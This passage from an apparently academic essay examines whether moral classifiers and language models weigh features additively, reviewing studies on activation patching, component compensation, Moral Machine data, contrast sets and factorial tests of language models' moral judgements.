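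Some unnatural states are harmless for some claims but not for others. If a change lies in the null space of the next layer, meaning the set of changes that its weights turn into zero, that layer's output stays the same. In the storing network, the difference between −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0 doesn't affect the output, so it is harmless if we only want to predict scores, but it matters a great deal if we want to know whether the pair contributes as a unit.

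The Mahalanobis distance can also help detect unnatural states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from ordinary activations is more than 2. If the patch also has a sizeable effect on the output, the software labels it pernicious.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distances of this kind can identify the false successes. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could also switch the pathways off, so they knew exactly which of their 1,405,500 interventions depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two simple measures of distance from the natural states scored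 between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out the false successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false successes were, if anything, closer to the natural states than the real ones. The Mahalanobis distance did well for some models and tasks and badly for others.

Liu and Chen's own method does better. It reruns the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual. The storing network's 1, 1, 0 is the second kind of state, since each unit has a value it takes in some real case.

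Training a direction to produce the right answer makes this problem worse. In the same pronoun task, when the planted pathways were detectable in single neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of distributed alignment search's successes came mostly from those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one search on a grammar task, though Liu and Chen had barred that search from using the genuine direction. Averaging over matched cases, as in the killing test, leaves less room for finding a false route, but Grant and colleagues' example shows that averages can find one too.

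Setting activations to zero isn't neutral either. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of eight language models while they processed one of two sentences, either by setting random activations to zero and enlarging the rest (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then asked each model which sentence had been disturbed. With a strong enough disturbance, every model answered correctly at least about 80 per cent of the time, and most reached 100 per cent. When given a single undisturbed sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, no model wrongly answered yes more than 12.6 per cent of the time.

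An ablation can therefore leave a trace that affects what a language model says later, but the trace might not change a moral verdict. At a range of strengths where the models could locate the disturbance, they still answered easy questions about the sentences with at least 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also disturbed every layer at once, whereas the killing test changes one direction at one point.

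### Components that make up for each other

Removing an internal component, like removing an input feature, can have too small an effect because another one may be enough by itself. If a network records killing in two places, removing one record may leave the verdict unchanged, and we might wrongly conclude that killing has no share of its own in the combination.

Sometimes the second component contributes little until the first is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so the compensation did not come from training with parts missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measurements of each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. It proposes removing the main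 components first and then checking which of the others have become more important.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten attention heads that retrieve information, one at a time, from a small model, Pythia-410M. As more heads were removed, the backup components contributed more. Other heads that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less, and by the tenth removal they had almost stopped.

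Compensation also occurs in models that take tables of features, which are closer to a simple moral classifier. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) shows that performance falls when a layer is skipped but recovers in later layers. In one of these models, TabPFN 2.5, performance usually did not recover when an early layer was skipped. A test on such a model could therefore make a feature look more important only because the network processes it early.

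Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much these effects can distort a ranking of components. We can measure a component's importance by removing its signal from a working run, or by restoring the signal to a run that lacks it. The two results differ by an interaction between the component and the rest of the model, whose formula has the same four terms as the one for killing and freedom. When the prompts for the two runs differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, both methods ranked GPT-2's attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For larger differences between prompts and larger versions of GPT-2, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. In the indirect-object task, patching all 144 heads of the smallest version did less damage than patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit. It would therefore be sensible to test killing and freedom both ways, by subtracting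 the killing direction from one case and adding it to the matched case without killing.

"Compensation" suggests that a component responds to damage, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing new switches on. Instead of just removing the main signal, they weakened it by degrees and then reversed it. Of the 81 other directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in a straight line:

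contribution = own amount + γ × signal

Here γ is a fixed number for each direction. It was negative for 52 directions, which the researchers call counterweights. These oppose the main signal in ordinary use, so weakening the signal also weakens their opposition. One neuron in Gemma went from opposing the model's answer (−2.1) to supporting it (+3.9). *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) likewise finds that layers correct one another on nearly every word or word fragment when nothing is ablated.

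The Gemma neuron reverses direction, as a reason can under holism, but a rule with two fixed numbers describes the neuron well over the signal's natural range.

We could also improve the killing test by weakening the signal gradually, subtracting a quarter of the killing direction, then half, and so on, to see whether the score changes steadily or jumps. A jump would suggest that the network treats killing as either present or absent at that point. But a steady change wouldn't show that killing contributes separately. If the pair's contribution is the product of a killing signal and a freedom signal, it falls in a straight line as we remove the killing signal, even though neither signal contributes anything without the other.

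## Do today's moral classifiers and language models weigh features separately?

Networks trained on people's choices in traffic dilemmas mostly behave as if they gave each feature its own weight. It is harder to tell whether language models do, because measuring an interaction between two features requires scores for all four combinations, and many experiments on these models change only one thing at a time.

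### Fifteen million choices about a runaway car

The largest body of evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide which of two groups a self-driving car should kill. It collected about forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. The groups contain up to twenty kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs, and they may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal.

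Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted several models to the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Their main additive model gives each kind of character a weight and adds up the weights in each group. It then subtracts one penalty if saving the group means swerving and another if the group is crossing illegally. The more one group's total exceeds the other's, the more likely people should be to save it. The researchers compared this with a neural network that received the same information and could combine it in any way. They tested every model on a fifth of the data that they had kept out of training:

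| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| weights for characters only | 71.9% |
| weights and penalties | 75.6% |
| with added rules about how the two groups differ | 76.4% |
| with combinations of two rules or penalties as well | 76.4% |
| with combinations of three as well | 76.8% |
| neural network | 76.8% |

People disagree about these dilemmas, so no model could match close to 100 per cent of their choices. Even a table of the majority's answers to every dilemma would match only 80.4 per cent. The additive model in the second row comes within 1.2 points of the network, which suggests that interactions matter little for most dilemmas.

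In some dilemmas, though, the additive model predicts people's choices badly. Suppose the car is heading for a person who is crossing illegally, and could swerve and hit an animal that is crossing legally. The two penalties together outweigh the difference between a person and an animal, so the model often predicts that people will choose to kill the person. In one such dilemma, it predicted that 70 per cent would do so, but only 30 per cent did. The network predicted 27 per cent.

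Agrawal and colleagues dealt with this by adding a rule that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. They then had to make an exception for criminals, whom people were less inclined to protect. A holist would call criminality a disabler, or at least an attenuator, of the protection humans normally get. The improved model still adds up its terms, but some describe combinations of the original features, so the last rows of the table don't support separate weights for the characters.

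The researchers then registered their predictions and ran three experiments with new participants. One confirmed that people choosing between a human and a dog saved the human 11 to 28 per cent less often when the human was a criminal. This experiment alone couldn't detect an interaction, since an additive model with a low weight for criminals predicts the same result. To detect one, we would also need to know how much less often people save criminals when the alternative is another human.

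The second experiment was a much better test. Participants chose between a child and an old adult, or between the same two with an ordinary adult added to each side. In an additive model the added adults cancel out, so the choice shouldn't change. When the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal, seven of eight comparisons showed no significant change. When the child's side was crossing illegally, three of four showed a significant change. Illegal crossing still counted against a group if only children were doing it, but it counted less, perhaps because people don't hold children responsible. This kind of attenuation is compatible with a weak contributory standard but not a strong one.

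In the third experiment, people were more lenient toward some pedestrians than others when there was no signal. They treated the missing signal as halfway between legal and illegal crossing if the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, but almost as illegal crossing if it was heading for a man or a large person. All four effects the researchers predicted were significant. The researchers measured these effects in percentages, so a change of scale might account for part of the difference.

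### Why a better fit doesn't prove an interaction

A neural network can predict choices better than an additive model even when the choices involve no interactions between features. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) shows this with simulated participants, 3,000 in each dataset, whose choices all come from weighted sums. The network still beat a Bayesian model when the participants' weights had a skewed distribution, because the Bayesian model assumed a normal one.

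Pooling people's choices can also create an interaction between features that no individual's choices show. Suppose half of a population cares only about feature A and the other half only about feature B. Each person's score is 4 if the feature they care about is present and 0 otherwise. A logistic curve turns a score of 0 into a 50 per cent chance of approving an act and a score of 4 into 98 per cent. Averaged over everyone, approval is 50 per cent with neither feature, 74 per cent with either one and 98 per cent with both. Converted back into scores, these averages are 0, 1.05, 1.05 and 4, so the interaction is 4 − 1.05 − 1.05 + 0 = 1.9. A classifier trained on the pooled answers would learn this interaction, but it would not be evidence that anybody's reasons behave holistically.

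### A transformer with two layers

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer on Moral Machine data and examined its internal workings. They presented the work, *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, at a workshop on machine ethics in January 2026. The network has two layers and about 104,000 parameters. For each dilemma it receives 46 numbers, 23 for each outcome, which record how many of each kind of character are present. It correctly predicted people's choices in 77 per cent of 1.7 million dilemmas that it hadn't seen in training.

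They first estimated how much each character matters by running the network on 20,000 invented dilemmas and fitting a linear regression to its outputs. On average, a pregnant woman in a group raised the probability of saving that group by 0.12, and a girl raised it by 0.09. A criminal lowered it by 0.10, an old woman by 0.06 and a homeless person by 0.04.

These numbers measure how much each character counts relative to the others, so they shouldn't be read as contributory standards. The regression holds the size of each group fixed, so a homeless person who joins a group takes somebody else's place. The −0.04 means that a homeless person counts for less than the characters who might have been there instead, not that saving a homeless person counts against an outcome. Ordinary men and women also came out slightly negative, at −0.01 to −0.02, but it would be implausible to infer from this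 that the network has a standard against saving them.

The regression has no interaction terms, so it couldn't have detected an interaction. Anyone with the same 20,000 outputs could test for interactions by adding a term for each pair of entries within a group (253 pairs per group) and checking whether the predictions improve on dilemmas left out of the fit.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing additivity. The researchers estimated a weight for each character from comparisons between pairs, then added up the weights in real dilemmas. The network preferred the group with the higher total in 92.1 per cent of 350,000 dilemmas. Always picking the side that won more often would have scored 77.7 per cent, so the sum closes about 65 per cent of the gap between that baseline and full agreement. The sum and the network disagree in about 28,000 dilemmas. This may be due to interactions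 or to poor estimates of the weights, and fitting the best possible weights would help to tell which.

Goel and colleagues also searched the second layer for neurons that carry this total. They found 45 out of 256 whose activity indicated which side had the higher total about 95 per cent of the time. Switching these neurons off lowered the agreement from 92.1 to 90.8 per cent, while switching off 45 random neurons made almost no difference. So the 45 neurons affect the verdict, but most of the agreement remains without them. Perhaps the network also records the total elsewhere, as the earlier examples of compensation suggest. The ablation tested whether the network uses a record of the total, and a network that does so can still add interactions to that total.

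Their remaining results can't show interactions. Attention in the first layer correlated with the network's treatment of criminals, and attention in the second layer correlated with its preference for humans over animals. They suggest that the preference for humans requires the network to consider several characters together. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' finding that the human-animal rule depends on who is in both groups, but a correlation with attention is weak evidence about what the network computes.

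For single dilemmas, they divided the credit for a verdict among the entries. In a choice between three men and three criminals, the entry for criminals accounted for 27 per cent of the evidence for the preferred side. The method discards negative evidence and makes the shares add up to 100 per cent. Like Shapley values, these shares can be calculated for any verdict, whether or not the network reaches it by adding anything up.

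### What an average effect hides

Researchers have also given Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. Goel and colleagues cite a study of 52 models in which the larger ones came closer to people's aggregate preferences. Such studies usually report average effects, such as how much being young changes a character's chance of being saved, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas.

Here are the effects of youth in two invented models, when half the dilemmas involve illegal crossing:

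| | Crossing legally | Crossing illegally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Model B | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The averages are the same, but in Model B youth counts against anyone who is crossing illegally. Model A could have a strong contributory standard in favour of the young, whereas Model B doesn't even have a weak one. The average also depends on the mix of dilemmas. If four fifths of them involved illegal crossing, Model B's average would be −0.02, and a researcher might report that it slightly favours the old, even though the model hadn't changed.

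A language model could therefore match people on every average effect and still choose differently in many dilemmas. Reporting the effects separately for legal and illegal crossing would reveal this reversal. The same method would work for every pair of attributes, but it would need more dilemmas.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) describes a set of 640 dilemmas that might be large enough to test whether features interact. The dilemmas vary the characters' gender, age, social status and fitness, and each has two groups of one to five people. One person can have 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 135 descriptions, so one-against-one dilemmas alone have 18,225 versions, and 640 is a small sample. But age and status have only 15 combinations, so if the dilemmas covered these evenly, each combination would appear in at least forty, which is enough to detect a large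 interaction.

Each attribute can also be undisclosed. This avoids much of the trouble that Guarini's dummy caused, because a sentence that doesn't mention someone's age is ordinary English, and a language model will have been trained on many like it. The model may still assume a value for the missing attribute, as people do when they picture a doctor as middle-aged.

The same study collects a reason with every decision, so we can also test whether the stated reason made a difference. Suppose a model saves a doctor instead of a homeless man and explains that the doctor can save other people. We can ask again without disclosing either person's occupation. If the model now chooses the other person, occupation made a difference, as the explanation implied. If it makes the same choice, the stated reason may have been irrelevant, or some other difference between the two people may have been enough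 on its own. As with kindness and the promise to your grandmother, we would have to remove both reasons to find out. Even a correct explanation would cover only one dilemma.

### Small changes to written cases

Before researchers turned to general-purpose language models, they trained specialised ones on labelled moral texts. The best known is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on more than 1.6 million judgements. Fitzgerald reports that it was 98.1 per cent accurate at choosing between two labels. Its accuracy soon led others to ask what it had learned, and Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir examined its moral philosophy in a paper for *The 2nd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2022).

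Fitzgerald's own contrast sets start from 333 entries in Moral Stories, a dataset in which each entry has a social norm, a situation, an intention, an action and a consequence. The original classifier was 99.8 per cent accurate. Fitzgerald changed the entries in several ways:

| What changed | Does the correct label change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | | 99.8% |
| the norm, to a misleading one | no | 98.8% |
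| the wording, to hint at a verdict | no | 77% |
| a factual detail | yes | 51% |

Swapping the characters' genders, or giving them names from other ethnic groups, made a negligible difference.

With an accuracy of 51 per cent on the factual changes, the classifier must have changed its verdict in about half of the cases where it should have. These changes, sometimes to only three to five words, were meant to reverse the correct label. The classifier had almost always been right about the originals, so it would have scored close to zero if it had ignored the changes. It was therefore not quite guessing at random. It should never have changed its verdict in response to the wording changes, but it did so in nearly a quarter of cases. One wording change replaced "throwing away children's clothes" with throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children. As Fitzgerald acknowledges,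 it is debatable whether this changes only the wording, since the second version suggests that the person could easily have donated them.

The dataset itself is a likely explanation. *Moral Stories* (2020) reports that classifiers remained 98 to 99 per cent accurate when they received only the action and its consequence. The story writers tended to give good acts good consequences and bad acts bad ones, so a classifier could succeed by judging whether the consequence sounded pleasant. Such a classifier might not weigh the other features at all, separately or together, and would miss a changed detail in the situation if the consequence stayed the same.

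Fitzgerald's results show that classifiers respond to the wrong features, but not how they combine features. Each comparison uses an original and one altered version, so it measures the marginal effect of a change in a single context. The same limitation applies to the contrast set in *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which contains 200 pairs of sentences for testing language models. Three annotators judged whether each small edit reversed the moral label, for instance whether it matters morally that somebody crushed a mosquito instead of a snail.

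Two more sentences would turn this pair into a test for interactions. We could ask about crushing a snail on purpose, a snail by accident, a mosquito on purpose and a mosquito by accident. If the animal matters only when the act is deliberate, we could see that from the four scores, but not from the original pair.

### Factorial tests of language models

*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports interaction terms from a factorial experiment, which crosses every level of one feature with every level of another. Language models rated one set of items that varied in moral quality and grammar, and another set that varied in moral quality and economic value. Each set had 68 items, about six for each of the twelve combinations.

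In two of the models, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1, none of the eight interactions was statistically significant. The experiment was probably large enough to detect any sizeable interaction. In Mistral Small 4's moral ratings, the interaction with grammar accounted for about one four-hundredth as much of the variation as moral quality did. Moral quality still affected both models' ratings of grammar and economic value, though it shouldn't have. It seems to have shifted those ratings by roughly the same amount at every level of grammar or economic value.

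This is fairly good evidence of addition, but only between moral quality and a non-moral feature. Moral quality is a single feature in this experiment, so it would already include any interaction between killing and self-defence. An experiment would have to vary killing and self-defence separately to find that interaction.

Other recent experiments vary the circumstances of a judgement instead. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) induced emotions in seven models before asking for a verdict. On a set of claims about justice, this reversed the models' ranking in up to 20 per cent of cases, making an unreasonable claim rate as more acceptable than a reasonable one.

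Such a reversal shows an interaction only if both claims in a pair come with the same emotion. An additive model would then raise or lower both scores by the same amount and leave their order unchanged, so a reversal would mean that the emotion had changed how reasonableness counts. If only one claim comes with the emotion, a large enough separate contribution from the emotion could reverse the order without any interaction.

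*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) varies how a story is told and how the question is asked while keeping the moral conflict the same. Both changes affect the verdict, and in many cases they affect whether the model blames the narrator. A feature's effect measured with one form of question may therefore not hold for another. If killing lowers the score by 3 when the model must choose from a list of labels but by 1 when it can answer freely, neither number can be treated as the only weight of killing. The four cells of an interaction test should all use the same form of question, and it would be wise to repeat the test with another form.

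### Steering a verdict from inside

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, changed a language model's internal activations to make its moral judgements more or less permissive. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally..." and "Lying to save face is morally...". For each pair, they subtracted the first sentence's activations from the second's, scaled the difference, and added it while the model read the first sentence. They then measured how far the model's preference shifted between words such as "acceptable" and words such as "wrong".

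When they changed ten layers at once, 20.1 per cent of the pairs moved in the expected direction by more than a threshold based on neutral sentences. When they changed only the five most responsive neurons in late layers, all 284 pairs moved as expected, and reversing the change reversed the effect. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the threshold for neurons was half as high and the researchers had already tested each neuron and reversed its change if it pushed the wrong way. They also acknowledge that they chose the steering strength using the same pairs on which they reported success.

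The experiment couldn't have detected an interaction between moral features, because each pair varies one phrase and has its own steering direction. But the materials could be adapted to test for one with little change, since another pair compares stealing to save lives with stealing for personal gain. We could take the direction for "to save lives" from sentences about lying and add it to sentences about stealing. If this made stealing more acceptable by about as much as mentioning the lives does, the purpose would make much the same contribution in both contexts. If the direction worked only for lying, the model might represent "lying to save lives" in a way that doesn't carry over to other acts.

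### A sympathetic account that counts against the act

The clearest sign of a reversal comes from *Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous manuscript marked as under review for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, so its findings should be treated as preliminary. The researchers wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of 100 events from the fictional worlds of *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They then asked the model whether each act was justified and measured how much higher it scored "Yes" than "No", before it converted those scores into probabilities.

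They compared Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, the sympathetic account of an event scored on average 0.04 higher than the condemning one, a difference indistinguishable from zero. After tuning, it scored 12.18 higher. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activations which account it had been given, with 92 per cent accuracy before tuning and about 97 per cent after. The untuned model's activations therefore contained information that had no measurable effect on its verdicts, which is another reason for caution about Guarini's map of hidden states.

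To find out where the tuned model uses the information, the researchers replaced the output of ten attention heads with its average over all the texts. The difference in score between the two versions fell from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads had almost no effect. They also patched activations from one version into the other at layer 20. Putting the condemning state into a sympathetic run produced 88.5 per cent of the full difference in score, compared with 52.1 per cent for putting the sympathetic state into a condemning run. These figures would be the same if the patched state and the rest of the network made separate contributions, so the effect of the patched state depends on the rest of the network. However, this interaction is between two parts of the model's representation of one story, not between two moral considerations.

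Although the average shift was 12.18, the sympathetic version scored lower than the condemning one in 17 of the 100 events. The researchers labelled every event by who tells the story, without looking at the model's answers. In 15 of the 17, the sympathetic version was a wrongdoer's own account of something plainly terrible, such as mass killing or the abuse of a child. Without these 15 events, the average shift rose to 15.22, which implies an average of about −5 in the 15. A sympathetic account usually made the model rate the act as more justified, but these wrongdoers' accounts made it rate the act as less justified.

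If this result holds up, the model has no weak standard in favour of acts described sympathetically. The manuscript's explanation is that the model already condemns these acts and the narrator's excuses don't change its verdict. That could explain an effect close to zero, but not one of −5. Perhaps the model counts the excuses against the narrator, as people often do.

A simpler explanation is possible, because the paired versions differ in more than tone. In one event, the sympathetic version is told by the man who unleashes an army of giants, and he explains what he is doing and why. The condemning version is told by a refugee boy whom the giants are about to crush. The wrongdoer's account may therefore contain facts about the act that the victim's doesn't, and those facts might count against the act in any context. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after they had seen which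 events went the wrong way. A new set of stories could settle the question by keeping the facts fixed and independently varying who tells the story and whether the teller makes excuses. This would show whether the same excuse raises the score when a bystander offers it and lowers it when the wrongdoer does.
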